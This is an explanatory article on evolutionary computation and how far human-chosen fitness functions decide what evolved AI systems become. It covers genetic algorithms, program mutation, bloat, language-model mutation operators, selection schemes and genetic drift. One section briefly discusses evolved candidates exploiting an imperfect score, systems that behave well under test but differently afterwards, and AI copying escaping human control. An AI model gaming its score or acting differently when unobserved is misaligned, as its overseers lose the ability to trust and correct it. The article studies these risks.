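# Evolving artificial intelligence: how evolutionary computation works and how far human selection decides the result

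## What evolutionary computation is and the claim about human selection

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods in which a computer keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem and repeatedly varies them, scores them and selects which to copy. A candidate can be a string of digits, a list of dimensions for a machine part, a neural network or a computer program. Genetic algorithms are one well-known branch of the field. The methods borrow from biology, but engineers use them as ordinary tools. In *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, Eiben and Smith describe how such a search produced an antenna on NASA's ST5 spacecraft after going through thousands of designs, many with shapes that an expert would have been unlikely to draw.

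In an evolutionary search, a person decides what counts as a good candidate. Whether this means that people also determine what kind of AI emerges depends on the details of the process.

### The loop

Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, write the procedure as a short loop that fits every branch of the field:

1. Create an initial population, usually by sampling the possible candidates at random.
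2. Score every candidate. The rule that assigns the score is the fitness function, and the score is the candidate's fitness.
3. Select parents in a way that favours high scores. In most versions even a weak candidate keeps some chance.
4. Make offspring with variation operators. Mutation changes one parent at random; crossover mixes two.
5. Score the offspring and put them in the place of some or all of the old population.

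Steps 3 to 5 then repeat, and each pass produces a new generation. The run ends when the computing budget runs out or when the best score has not improved for a set time.

The evaluator, which applies the fitness function, may be a few lines of code, another AI model or a person looking at a screen. Selection pressure is how much a better score raises a candidate's expected number of offspring.

Mutation and crossover change a candidate's genotype, its inherited description, while the evaluator scores its phenotype, the working thing or behaviour which that description produces. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, give the example of a chemical plant. The phenotype is a setting of the plant's pumps, heaters and coolers, and the genotype may be a string of binary digits that a decoding function turns into those settings. Eiben and Smith point out that robots add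 a further step, because a robot's behaviour depends on its surroundings as well as on its body and controller. This makes the link between the genotype and the scored behaviour weak and noisy.

### One generation by hand

Take strings of eight binary digits and let the fitness function count the ones, so that the best possible string, 11111111, scores 8. The standard genetic algorithm, as Eiben and Schoenauer describe it, gives each string a chance of becoming a parent equal to its share of the total score. It then applies crossover and rare digit flips, and the children replace all the parents. Here is a starting population of four:

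| String | Genotype | Score | Chance in each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10110010 | 4 | 25% |
| B | 01000100 | 2 | 12.5% |
| C | 11101011 | 6 | 37.5% |
| D | 00011110 | 4 | 25% |

The scores add up to 16, for a mean of 4. Four random draws pick the parents, and the same string can be picked more than once. Suppose the draws pick C, A, C and D. B drops out. Its chance of missing all four draws was (7/8)⁴, or about 59%.

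Next, C pairs with A, and they swap all digits after the fourth. C also pairs with D, and they swap all digits after the third. Mutation then flips each digit with a probability of one in sixteen, an average of two flips among the 32 digits. In this example, it turns the fifth digit of the first child into a one and the first digit of the second child into a zero.

| Child | After crossover | After mutation | Score |
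|---|---|---|---|
| Start of C, end of A | 11100010 | 11101010 | 5 |
| Start of A, end of C | 10111011 | 00111011 | 5 |
| Start of C, end of D | 11111110 | 11111110 | 7 |
| Start of D, end of C | 00001011 | 00001011 | 3 |

The mean has gone from 4 to 5 and the best score from 6 to 7. All of the rise in the mean came from selection. The chosen parents, with C counted twice, already averaged 5; crossover only moved ones between strings, and the two mutations cancelled out. The draw was lucky, since parents from this population would average 4.5 over many draws. Crossover did produce a string with seven ones, which no parent had. If that string now pairs with either of the children that end in 1, and they swap only the last digit, the search will end with a string of eight ones.

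Full replacement discarded C even though C beat three of the four children. To avoid such losses, many versions of the algorithm carry the best candidates unchanged into the next generation.

The fitness function is the only part that refers to ones; the drawing, swapping and flipping do not. Eiben and Schoenauer say that the fitness function is very often the only information about the problem in the algorithm, and that scoring takes up 99% of the computation in most real applications. This is the best reason to think that whoever writes the function decides the result.

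### Natural and artificial selection

Selection needs neither a computer nor a scoring rule. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Fitness is heritable, in the sense that parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations.

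Lewontin wrote that the population will undergo evolutionary change while these three conditions hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, though he offers two new formulations. The eight-bit strings meet all three conditions because they differ, their scores give them unequal chances of reproducing, and a string full of ones tends to have children with many ones.

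The conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance and do not even require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Lewontin also reports test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues supplied RNA molecules with an enzyme that copies them. When the mixture contained a chemical that hinders copying, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the ordinary form by more than a thousand to one after 41 minutes. The experimenters chose the chemical, but nobody had to inspect the molecules and pick out the mutant, because its fitness was its faster copying.

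In this sense, an observer works out fitness in nature afterwards. In an evolutionary algorithm, Eiben and Smith write, fitness is fixed beforehand and drives reproduction. They estimate that people have practised artificial selection, deciding which plants and animals reproduce, for about twice as long as they have used wheels, and for most of that time without knowing how inheritance worked. Breeders could influence only survival and mating, whereas a programmer also designs the genotype and the variation operators, sets the population size and decides when the run stops. This is why Eiben and Smith write that people have become "active masters" of such processes.

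Sometimes a person does the selecting directly. *Machines that Think*, Lemley's magazine feature on the field, describes how the British artist William Latham works with a program called Mutator. Latham picks a shape and the program generates nine variants of it. He picks the one he likes best, gets nine more, and continues until he is satisfied. He compared the job to a gardener's because he no longer made the forms but decided which ones lived. He also found that pleasing forms could suddenly go badly wrong.

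### From Turing's child machine to genetic programming

Eiben and Smith trace the idea of using evolution to solve problems to a 1948 report by the mathematician Alan Turing. Two years later, Turing (1950) made a more specific proposal. He wanted a program that could pass for a human in written conversation, and he estimated that writing it by hand might take about sixty programmers fifty years. He proposed instead to write a much simpler program that simulated a child's mind, and then to educate it. Since the first attempt was unlikely to succeed, the experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it did better or worse. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment takes the place of natural selection.

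Turing expected this process to be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for random mutations, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

Two other remarks in the same section of Turing's paper give reasons for caution about relying on the experimenter's judgment. Turing wrote that a teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine, even while able to predict some of its behaviour. He also wrote that a teacher who can communicate only through rewards and punishments can pass on no more information than the number of them allows. A fitness score is similarly limited, because the search receives only a number for each candidate, however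 much the score's author had in mind.

Working programs followed within about ten years. Bäck and colleagues date the first efforts to the late 1950s and attribute the field's long obscurity largely to weak computers. In the early 1960s Lawrence Fogel, at the aerospace company General Dynamics in San Diego, set out to create artificial intelligence by evolving finite-state machines. A finite-state machine is an abstract device with a limited number of internal states. It reads one symbol at a time and, depending on its current state, outputs a symbol and moves to a new state. Fogel's machines had to predict the next symbol in a sequence, and a payoff function scored the predictions. Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965) describe a procedure in which a random mutation of one machine yields an offspring, both machines run through the recorded history, and the one with the higher score becomes the new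 parent. They also penalized machines for complexity.

Thirty years later Fogel, Angeline and Fogel, in *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines*, returned to one of the original tasks, predicting a sequence that repeats the twelve symbols 101110011101. They evolved a population of 100 machines for 750 generations, with mutations that could add or delete a state, change the starting state, or alter an output or a transition. The best machine's accuracy, averaged over 50 runs, rose towards 100%. The experimenters supplied the sequence and a count of correct predictions, and mutation and selection produced the machines' inner workings.

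In Germany, also in the 1960s, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies for engineering problems. They tested the method early on with a folding plate in a wind tunnel. Their candidates were lists of real numbers, and mutation added a small random amount to each number. Later versions also stored the typical size of these changes in the genotype, so that size evolved along with the numbers. John Holland, at the University of Michigan, started from a theoretical interest in how systems adapt. His genetic algorithms used strings of binary digits and relied mainly on crossover. In the early 1990s John Koza promoted genetic programming, in which the candidates are computer programs stored as branching trees of operations. According to Bäck and colleagues, the older schools worked in isolation until meetings around that time, and "evolutionary computation" became the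 common name only then.

### The claim and what it needs

These founders had different goals, but in all their systems a person set the criterion of success. Lemley describes the fitness function as a test for cost, simplicity, speed or whatever other qualities "the programmer desires". The claim about human selection extends this to AI in general, holding that if people choose the criteria by which AI systems get copied, they determine which systems emerge.

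"Determine" can mean two things here. It may mean only that different criteria lead to different results, which is hardly in doubt. Had the fitness function counted zeros, B would have been the likeliest parent in the first table and C the least likely. The stronger meaning is that people who choose the criteria thereby get the system they had in mind, including what that system goes on to pursue, and that this stays true as copying continues. Only the stronger version would give anyone a reason to be calm about evolved AI. It needs four things to hold together:

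1. The score captures the intention.
2. Variation supplies what the score asks for, without unwanted companions.
3. Selected behaviour fixes what the system pursues.
4. People keep control of which systems get copied.

The eight-bit strings meet these conditions easily. The person selecting them cares only about the number of ones, and any digit can flip without changing the others. A string has no goals and cannot copy itself.

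An AI system could differ from a string on every one of these points. Its designers' scoring rule may only approximate what they want, so a search may find an exploit, a candidate that scores highly without doing the intended task. Variation may never produce the trait they want, and then selection can't bring it about. Variation may also produce that trait tied to another. Biologists call it a correlated response when an unselected trait changes because offspring inherit it together with a selected one.

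The third requirement concerns the internal causes of behaviour. An evaluator scores what a candidate does during the test, but two systems might act the same way there for different internal reasons, then act differently when circumstances change. Turing's teacher, who can partly predict the pupil's behaviour without knowing what goes on inside, would have trouble telling them apart.

Human selection also depends on control of copying, because a perfect scoring rule is useless to people who no longer decide what reproduces. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control the copying, as Latham did with his shapes. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from the environment and no person controls copying. Lewontin's conditions do not require a breeder, so if AI systems vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, they will evolve whether or not anyone has written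 a fitness function. Which scenario is more likely was disputed in 2025 and 2026, in a debate over whether AI can stay domesticated.

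## How programs are encoded, mutated and recombined

The encoding, which is the form a genotype takes, and the variation operators together settle which offspring can appear and how often.

### The main encodings

Bit strings are easy to vary because flipping any digit gives another valid string. The effect of a flip depends on how the program decodes the string. In ordinary binary notation, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so changing a setting from 7 to 8 requires flipping all four digits, while flipping only the first changes it from 7 to 15. Some designers therefore use Gray code, a binary notation in which consecutive numbers differ in only one digit.

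A list of numbers, called a vector, avoids the problem. In the 1980s the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a program that drew biomorphs, branching figures that can look like trees or insects, from lists of nine whole numbers. According to *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024), eight of the numbers set the directions and lengths of the lines, the ninth sets the number of rounds of branching, and a mutation raises or lowers one number by one.

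In a program tree, each branching point holds an operation such as addition, and each end holds an input or a constant. Trees have no fixed size, so evolution can lengthen a program as well as adjust it. The researcher must often list beforehand which operations, variables and control structures the trees may contain. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) points out that this list limits what can evolve.

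A program written in a language such as Python or C can import any library and define new functions as it needs them, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of functions. But source code has a strict grammar and its parts depend on each other, so a random edit can break the program.

### Mutation and crossover on two expressions

Suppose a search has to find a formula that gives 2, 4 and 8 when x is 0, 1 and 2. One answer is x² + x + 2. The evaluator adds up a candidate's errors at the three points, so a lower total is better.

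| Program | Expression | Symbols | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | (x × x) + 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Parent 2 | (x − 1) × (x + 2) | 7 | 12 |
| Parent 1 after a point mutation | (x × x) − 3 | 5 | 18 |
| First child of crossover | (x × x) + (x + 2) | 7 | 0 |
| Second child of crossover | (x − 1) × 3 | 5 | 14 |

The point mutation replaced one symbol, the plus sign of parent 1, and raised the error from 2 to 18. Subtree crossover picks a symbol in each parent and swaps them, along with everything below them in the tree. Here it exchanged the 3 in parent 1 for the (x + 2) in parent 2, which gave one perfect child and one worse than either parent. No change to a single symbol in either parent would have produced the right formula. The parents have five and seven symbols, so 35 swaps are possible, and only this one works.

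Genetic programming also uses subtree mutation, which replaces a branch with a randomly generated one. All three operators always produce a valid formula, because each arithmetic operation accepts any number as input. The exception is division by zero, which designers usually define to return a fixed value.

### Why random edits break ordinary code

A mutation to source code can stop the program from running, even if it only removes one bracket. The survey *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) also notes that mutating code character by character leaves far too many possible edits. If a program has 200 characters and each has 94 possible replacements, there are 18,800 ways to change one character and about 176 million ways to change two, and hardly any of these changes improve the program.

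Editing whole statements helps programs survive mutation. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) took 22 programs, including the compression tool bzip2 and the search tool grep, and randomly copied, deleted or swapped statements or machine-level instructions. They edited only code that the programs' tests exercise, because an edit to untested code would look harmless. On average, 36.8% of the edited programs still passed all their tests.

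Schulte and colleagues stress the first figure because people often think of software as brittle. But a program that still passes its old tests is rarely better. When the researchers examined 35 harmless edits to a sorting program by hand, all 35 versions still sorted correctly, and the differences were trivial. Twelve changed only the spacing of the output, ten changed internal values of no consequence, and six added redundant computation. Sometimes, though, a harmless edit was useful. The researchers planted bugs in 11 programs and made 5,000 variants of each, holding back the tests that would expose the bug. In eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to fix it.

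Improvements that need several matching edits are much harder to find this way. If each edit has a one in a thousand chance of occurring, five together have a one in a million billion chance. A program with only some of the edits may score no better than before.

### Bloat

Evolved program trees tend to grow during a run, often long after their scores have stopped improving. Researchers call this bloat. Subtree crossover can't cause bloat by itself, because a swap only moves symbols between trees. The parents in the table have 12 symbols between them, and so do their two children. In a search that uses only crossover, the growth has to come from larger offspring surviving more often.

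One explanation is that padding protects a program from harmful changes. Parent 1 could also be written as (x × x) + 3 + 0 × (x − 7). A change inside the last bracket has no effect, because the program multiplies the result by zero. If most changes elsewhere do harm, the padded version will more often produce offspring that score as well as it does, and padding will spread without improving anything. Another explanation is that very short programs usually score badly, so selection removes them and the average length rises.

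Schulte and colleagues found some evidence for the first explanation. They started from a sorting program of fewer than 200 machine instructions, made random edits, and collected 100 variants that still passed the tests. They kept editing the variants in this way until each was 250 harmless edits from the original. Only passing the tests counted, so no variant could outscore another. The average program still got longer, and the share of further edits it could withstand rose. When the researchers discarded any variant longer than the original, this share still rose a little, so padding was probably only part of the reason. They tried this on one small program, so the result may not hold for evolved trees in general.

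The usual remedies are to limit size or penalize length, much as Fogel's group penalized complexity in the 1960s.

### Holland's schema theorem

Holland's 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* presents a theory of how crossover and selection work together in genetic algorithms. It analyses schemata, patterns that fix some digits of a string and leave the others open. The schema 11######, where # stands for 0 or 1, matches every eight-digit string that starts with two ones.

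According to his schema theorem, a pattern whose matching strings score above average will tend to gain copies in the next generation, provided that it is short and fixes few digits. A common way to write it is:

E(m′) ≥ m × (f / F) × (1 − c × d / (L − 1)) × (1 − μ)ᵏ

- m is the number of strings that match the pattern now, and E(m′) is the expected number in the next generation.
- f is the mean score of the matching strings, and F is the mean score of the whole population.
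- c is the probability that a pair of parents undergoes crossover, d is the distance between the outermost fixed digits, and L is the length of the string.
- μ is the probability that mutation flips any one digit, and k is the number of fixed digits.

The ratio f / F is the effect of selection. The next factor accounts for crossover cutting through the pattern, and the last is the chance that mutation leaves the fixed digits unchanged.

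Only one of the four strings bred by hand earlier, C, starts with two ones. It scored 6 against a mean of 4. Every pair underwent crossover, and each digit had a one in sixteen chance of flipping. The theorem therefore gives at least 1 × 6/4 × 6/7 × (15/16)², or about 1.13, expected copies of 11###### in the next generation. C is also the only string that matches 1######1. This pattern has the same score and the same number of fixed digits, but every cut separates its two ends, so the theorem's lower bound is zero copies.

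The theorem is correct, but it is a weak explanation of why genetic algorithms work because it holds for any fitness function. If the 256 possible eight-digit binary strings were given random scores, the theorem would still apply, but a pattern's past success would not help predict the scores of untried strings, and crossover would be no better than guessing. For crossover to help, good short patterns have to combine into good whole strings. The theorem does not establish this assumption, known as the building-block hypothesis, and whether it holds depends on the problem and the encoding.

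The formula also covers only one generation, and it can't predict steady growth over many generations because f changes as the population changes. It counts the copies that survive but not the new ones that crossover creates. In the worked example, crossover made a new match for 1######1 by joining the start of A to the end of C, though mutation then broke it.

### Selection can choose only among the variants it gets

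Holland's formula starts from the patterns already in the population. In most encodings, some phenotypes arise far more often than others because far more genotypes produce them.

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, measured how strong this bias can be. Their genotypes were bit strings that specified up to 16 kinds of square tile and which edges stick together. The phenotype was the shape that the tiles formed. All 13,079,255 possible shapes of exactly 16 tiles shared the highest fitness score. The researchers evolved populations of 100 genotypes with random bit flips and no crossover, and recorded which shapes took over.

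The 17 most symmetrical 16-tile shapes made up about 30% of the winners, but would have won only about once in 770,000 times if all the 16-tile shapes had been equally likely to arise. The fitness function rewarded only size, so the symmetry came from which variants arose most often. To check this, the researchers drew 100 million genotypes at random, without any selection, and found that the frequencies of the 16-tile shapes closely matched those in the evolutionary runs.

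A symmetrical shape repeats its parts, so a few instructions are enough to describe it, and much of the genotype can then vary freely. Johnston and colleagues compare this to typing at random into a programming language. A program that prints "01" 500 times takes 21 correct keystrokes, while typing its output directly takes 1,000. They express the general pattern as a bound:

P(p) ≤ 2^(−a × K(p) − b)

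Here P(p) is the probability that a random genotype produces phenotype p, K(p) estimates the length of the shortest description of p, and a and b are constants of the encoding. The bound requires complex forms to be rare but allows simple forms to be rare too. Johnston and colleagues also tested the pattern on models of RNA folding and the yeast cell cycle. They say the pattern may not hold for traits that depend on many genes, where variation may be more even.

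The 16-tile shapes were all equally fit. Martin and colleagues tested whether the bias can also decide the result when fitness differs. They started populations of 500 biomorphs from a drawing that could mutate into two fitter ones, and made every other drawing unviable. The fitter of the two was about 50 times less likely to arise. Across 1,000 runs for each combination of fitness values, the more common drawing usually took over before the fitter one had appeared. Making the rare drawing fitter could not make it appear sooner, because selection acts only on forms that already exist.

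That result depends on mutations being scarce. In a much larger population with more mutants per generation, both drawings would turn up early and selection would tend to favour the fitter one. When only a limited number of mutants can be tested, two people who use the same fitness function but different encodings should expect different results. The choice of encoding may therefore matter as much as the choice of fitness function.

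### Language models as mutation operators

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, often including code, to predict what comes next. When it is the mutation operator, it receives a parent program and an instruction to change the program, and its output becomes the offspring. The evaluator and the selection step can stay the same.

Lehman and colleagues used a model trained on code changes from the code-sharing site GitHub and the short messages programmers wrote to describe them. The model had learned to predict a plausible change from a file and a message. During the search, the researchers gave it one of three generic messages, such as a request for a small change to a function.

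The researchers first compared the language model with ordinary random mutation on a function that adds four binary digits and returns the remainder after division by two. They introduced up to five bugs, by misnaming the four variables and then replacing the two with a three, and counted how often a single mutation repaired them all. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts repaired all five. The language model, a small one with 300 million parameters, could repair all five. Its success rate dropped mainly when the fifth bug was added, which was of a different kind. The test suited the model because programmers often correct misnamed variables.

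Their main experiment was further from anything in the training data. The candidates were Python programs that built two-dimensional robots out of masses and springs, and each was scored by how far its robot travelled over flat ground. Each run began with one simple handwritten program and tested 1,024,000 offspring. The search kept the best robot for each of 1,728 combinations of height, width and mass, and runs from nearly all the starting programs filled almost the whole grid. Training the model further on the changes that had produced robots for the grid made it much better at mutating programs. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* describes a similar method for designing Super Mario Bros. levels. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and related systems have since applied language-model mutation to much harder problems.

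The model's mutations worked better after Lehman and colleagues rewrote the robot-building commands to look more like typical Python. So the variants a language model produces are biased by the code that people have already written. This bias makes working offspring more likely, but it could also pull the search back to familiar designs.

### Whether repeated mutation runs out of new forms

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested this by removing selection. For 300 steps, a language model changed a program, and each valid result became the next program to change, whatever it did. Each chain of changes held only one program at a time, which ruled out the chance loss of diversity that occurs in populations. The programs steered an agent around a grid and were written in a small language with commands for moving, turning, testing a condition and repeating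 an action.

The main experiment ran 150 chains with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. Another 150 chains used random subtree mutation. The researchers counted distinct programs and distinct skeletons. A skeleton is a program's structure without details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

Random mutation visited about 270 distinct programs and 143 distinct skeletons per chain. The median language-model chain visited about 10 skeletons. 87% of the language-model chains visited fewer than 20, so over 93% of the mutations in those chains led back to a skeleton already visited. New forms usually became scarce within 50 to 100 steps, and some chains ended up alternating between two programs.

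The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Gurkan and colleagues ran four wordings 30 times each from the same starting program, with these averages:

| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
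| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

The first wording did about as well as random mutation, but it is hard to predict which wordings will do so. Two other wordings, both requests for a change in structure, led to 28 and 124 distinct programs from the same starting point.

The results also varied by model. The researchers tried the four wordings on seven models, counting versions with and without reasoning (working through a problem before answering) separately. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all with the same skeleton, whereas GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached 301 programs and 225 skeletons. The researchers tested two models both with and without reasoning, and both explored more with it. They ran only one chain for each pairing of model and wording, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

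The comparison with random mutation is not quite fair. Many of the 50 wordings were requests for small changes, while subtree mutation can replace most of a program in one step. The experiment also didn't measure what the programs did, and most of the variety from random mutation may have been useless. The small language is much rarer in training data than Python, and the researchers didn't test the developers' largest models. Still, the same model and starting programs gave very different amounts of variety under different wordings, so the limits of the language can't explain the result. Drift towards a few standard structures seems common with cheap models and ordinary instructions, but avoidable.

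The model's training and the wording of the instruction narrow the range of such programs before anyone selects among them. Designers can counter this. The grid that Lehman and colleagues used protects unusual robots from competition with better but more ordinary ones, and Gurkan and colleagues suggest testing an instruction in chains without selection before relying on it. They think selection might also move a model away from the structures it usually produces, but they did not test this.

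## How selection and chance change a population

After the variation operators produce a set of candidates, a selection scheme uses their scores to set how many offspring each one has. The scheme is separate from the fitness function, which assigns the scores, so two people can score candidates by the same rule and still get different results if one lets the best candidate reproduce far more often. Chance also affects the result, because a population has a limited number of places and a random draw may skip a good candidate.

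### Three selection schemes

The eight-bit strings reproduced by fitness-proportional selection, in which a candidate's chance of being picked in each draw equals its share of the total score. Programmers often call this roulette-wheel selection, picturing each candidate as a slice of a wheel. A candidate's chance depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If the fitness function had added 100 points to every string's score, C's chance in each draw would have been 25.5% instead of 37.5%, and B, the worst string, would have had 24.5%. Chances also become nearly equal late in many runs, because most candidates then score almost as well as the best.

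Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random, makes the best of them a parent, and repeats this until there are enough parents. Only the order of the scores matters, so winning by 100 points is no better than winning by one. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) describes it as the standard choice in evolutionary computation because it is simple and fast. The size of the tournament sets the selection pressure. In a population of 100, the best candidate has on average about two offspring with tournaments of two and about four with tournaments of four.

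Truncation selection lets only the top-scoring part of the population reproduce, so a candidate just below the cut-off leaves no offspring. Lecture slides for a textbook by Eiben and Smith give one parent for every seven offspring as a traditional setting and one for every three as a more recent one.

### Takeover time

Takeover time, a common measure of selection pressure, is the number of generations that selection alone needs to fill a population with copies of its best member, starting from a single copy. Goldberg and Deb calculated it for several selection schemes in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*.

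For tournaments, let Q be the share of the population that is not a copy of the best candidate. Another candidate can win a tournament of size s only if none of the s entrants is a copy of the best, which has probability Qˢ. So after one generation the share falls from Q to Qˢ, and after t generations it is the starting share raised to the power sᵗ. In a population of N, the share starts at 1 − 1/N. Goldberg and Deb count the takeover as complete when it has fallen to 1/N, which gives approximately:

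t = (ln N + ln ln N) / ln s

For N = 100 and s = 2, this is (4.61 + 1.53) / 0.69, or about 9 generations without mutation. The best candidate's expected share of the population rises from 1% to 15% after four generations, 47% after six and 92% after eight.

The same population under other schemes would take the following times:

| Selection scheme | Takeover time, N = 100 |
|---|---|
| Tournaments of two | about 9 generations |
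| Tournaments of four | about 4 |
| Truncation, best half reproduces | about 7 |
| Truncation, best seventh reproduces | about 2 |
| Fitness-proportional, scores spread evenly from zero to the best | about 460 |

The truncation times are ln N divided by the logarithm of the number of offspring per parent, a formula from Eiben and Smith's slides, which attribute it to Goldberg and Deb. Fitness-proportional selection is so slow because it weakens as the mean score approaches the best score. A candidate that scores 6 averages 1.5 offspring when the mean is 4, but only 1.02 when the mean is 5.9.

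Goldberg and Deb point out that a real search still has to create the best solution, usually by combining parts of different candidates, so a short takeover time doesn't mean that the search solves its problem quickly. They treat the takeover time as a rough guide to how long a search can run before it depends mainly on mutation for anything new.

Their calculation also treats expected shares as certain. In the example with two-candidate tournaments, each tournament has about a 2% chance of including the best candidate. The probability that all 100 tournaments miss it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, in which case it is lost after one generation. Carrying the best candidate over unchanged prevents this loss but doesn't protect the second best.

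### Genetic drift

Chance can change a population even when every candidate has the same score. Biologists call this genetic drift and usually study it with the Wright-Fisher model, which *Population genetics* (2024) traces to Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. In the model, the population has a fixed size N, and each generation replaces the one before. Every new member copies a parent drawn at random from the old generation, and the same parent can be drawn more than once.

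*Structural Drift* (2010) compares genetic drift to flipping a coin whose bias keeps changing, because the share of heads in one round becomes the probability of heads in the next. Suppose that 50 members of a population of 100 carry variant X and the rest carry variant Y. The next generation will typically have between 45 and 55 carriers of X. If it has 55, the generation after that will vary around 55, because nothing pulls the number back to 50. Eventually the number of X carriers reaches 0 or 100 and stays there unless mutation brings the lost variant back. Biologists say a variant has reached fixation when every member carries it.

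The average speed of this loss depends on the population size, N. Diversity here means the probability that two randomly chosen members differ. Two offspring have the same parent with probability 1/N, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two members of the previous generation were. On average, diversity is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation. With N = 100 it halves in about 69 generations, and with N = 1,000 in about 693. Biology texts often give the rate of drift as 1/(2N) instead, and *Evolution as Explanation* (2022) explains that the 2 is there because each animal or plant in the model carries two sets of genes. The rate here is 1/N because a candidate in an evolutionary algorithm usually carries only one set.

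Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, measured drift in genetic algorithms. They gave every string the same score, turned off mutation and crossover, and counted the generations until all the strings were identical. They ran each setting 100 times. With random strings of 100 digits and roulette-wheel selection, populations of 100, 200 and 400 took an average of 205, 394 and 818 generations, or about two generations per member.

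The way a program makes its random draws also matters. Instead of spinning the roulette wheel N times, it can spin it once and read off N evenly spaced pointers. Each candidate then gets exactly one copy when all scores are equal. Gulayeva and colleagues found that none of the populations selected this way had become uniform by the time they stopped the runs at 100,000 generations.

A larger population doesn't always drift more slowly, either. One scheme in the same experiments ranked the candidates and made each one's chance of reproducing a fixed fraction of the chance of the one ranked above it. With a fraction of 0.9769, a population of 40 took 298 generations to become uniform, while a population of 300 took only 234. The chances fall off so steeply under this scheme that most of a large population leaves no offspring, so the extra members did little to slow drift.

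### The chance that an improvement takes over

A new variant starts with one copy, and even a better one may vanish before selection has had time to increase its numbers. The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived the probability that it will take over instead. Whitehead, Wilke and colleagues (2008), in *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations*, use his formula for organisms with one set of genes:

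P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here s is the selective advantage instead of the tournament size, so s = 0.01 means that carriers of the variant have on average 1% more offspring than the others. As s approaches zero, P approaches 1/N, because without selection each member of the population has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of all later members.

| Selective advantage | P for N = 100 | P for N = 1,000 |
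|---|---|---|
| −0.01 (slightly harmful) | 0.3% | about 4 in 100 billion |
| 0 (neutral) | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 18% |

With N = 100, a variant that appears once and has a 1% advantage is lost almost 98% of the time, and its chance of taking over is only about twice that of a neutral variant. The same improvement would have to appear about 30 times to have an even chance of taking over at least once. Much of the risk of loss comes at the start. According to *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, a slightly better variant in a large population of constant size has about a 37% chance of disappearing in its first generation.

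A larger population hardly changes the odds that a single copy of an improvement will spread. But it has more members that could produce the improvement, and it makes harmful variants far less likely to spread.

An advantage of 1% is small by the standards of evolutionary algorithms. Tournaments of two nearly double the best candidate's expected number of offspring, so a clear improvement usually survives. But small advantages are common under fitness-proportional selection, where a candidate that scores 101 among others that score 100 has an advantage of 1%.

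### The Price equation

The effects of selection can be separated from other changes with an equation that George Price published in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

- z is the value of some trait in a parent, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's mean for that trait from parents to offspring.
- w is the parent's relative fitness, its number of offspring divided by the average number.
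- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait across all the parents. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring, and it measures selection.
- Δz is the difference between a parent and its offspring, and E(w × Δz) is the average of that difference, with each parent counted in proportion to its offspring. It measures transmission, which includes the effects of mutation.

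In the first generation of eight-bit strings, for example, the trait is the number of ones, so A, B, C and D have values of 4, 2, 6 and 4. The draws picked A once, B never, C twice and D once. The average of w × z is (4 + 0 + 12 + 4) / 4, or 5, and subtracting the original mean of 4 leaves a covariance of 1. The transmission term was zero because crossover only moved ones around and the two mutations cancelled out. The mean therefore rose by 1.

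Gardner notes that biologists often replace the actual numbers of offspring with expected numbers to separate selection from luck. The expected numbers of parent places for the four strings, based on their scores, were 1, 0.5, 1.5 and 1, which gives a covariance of 0.5. So half of the rise in that generation came from the fitness function and half from a lucky draw.

Mutation would also have lowered the mean slightly, on average. When a string has more ones than zeros, mutation tends to remove more ones than it adds. At a mutation rate of one in sixteen, a string with seven ones loses an average of 0.375 ones per generation. The population stops improving when the loss from mutation equals the gain from selection, even though the fitness function still rewards more ones.

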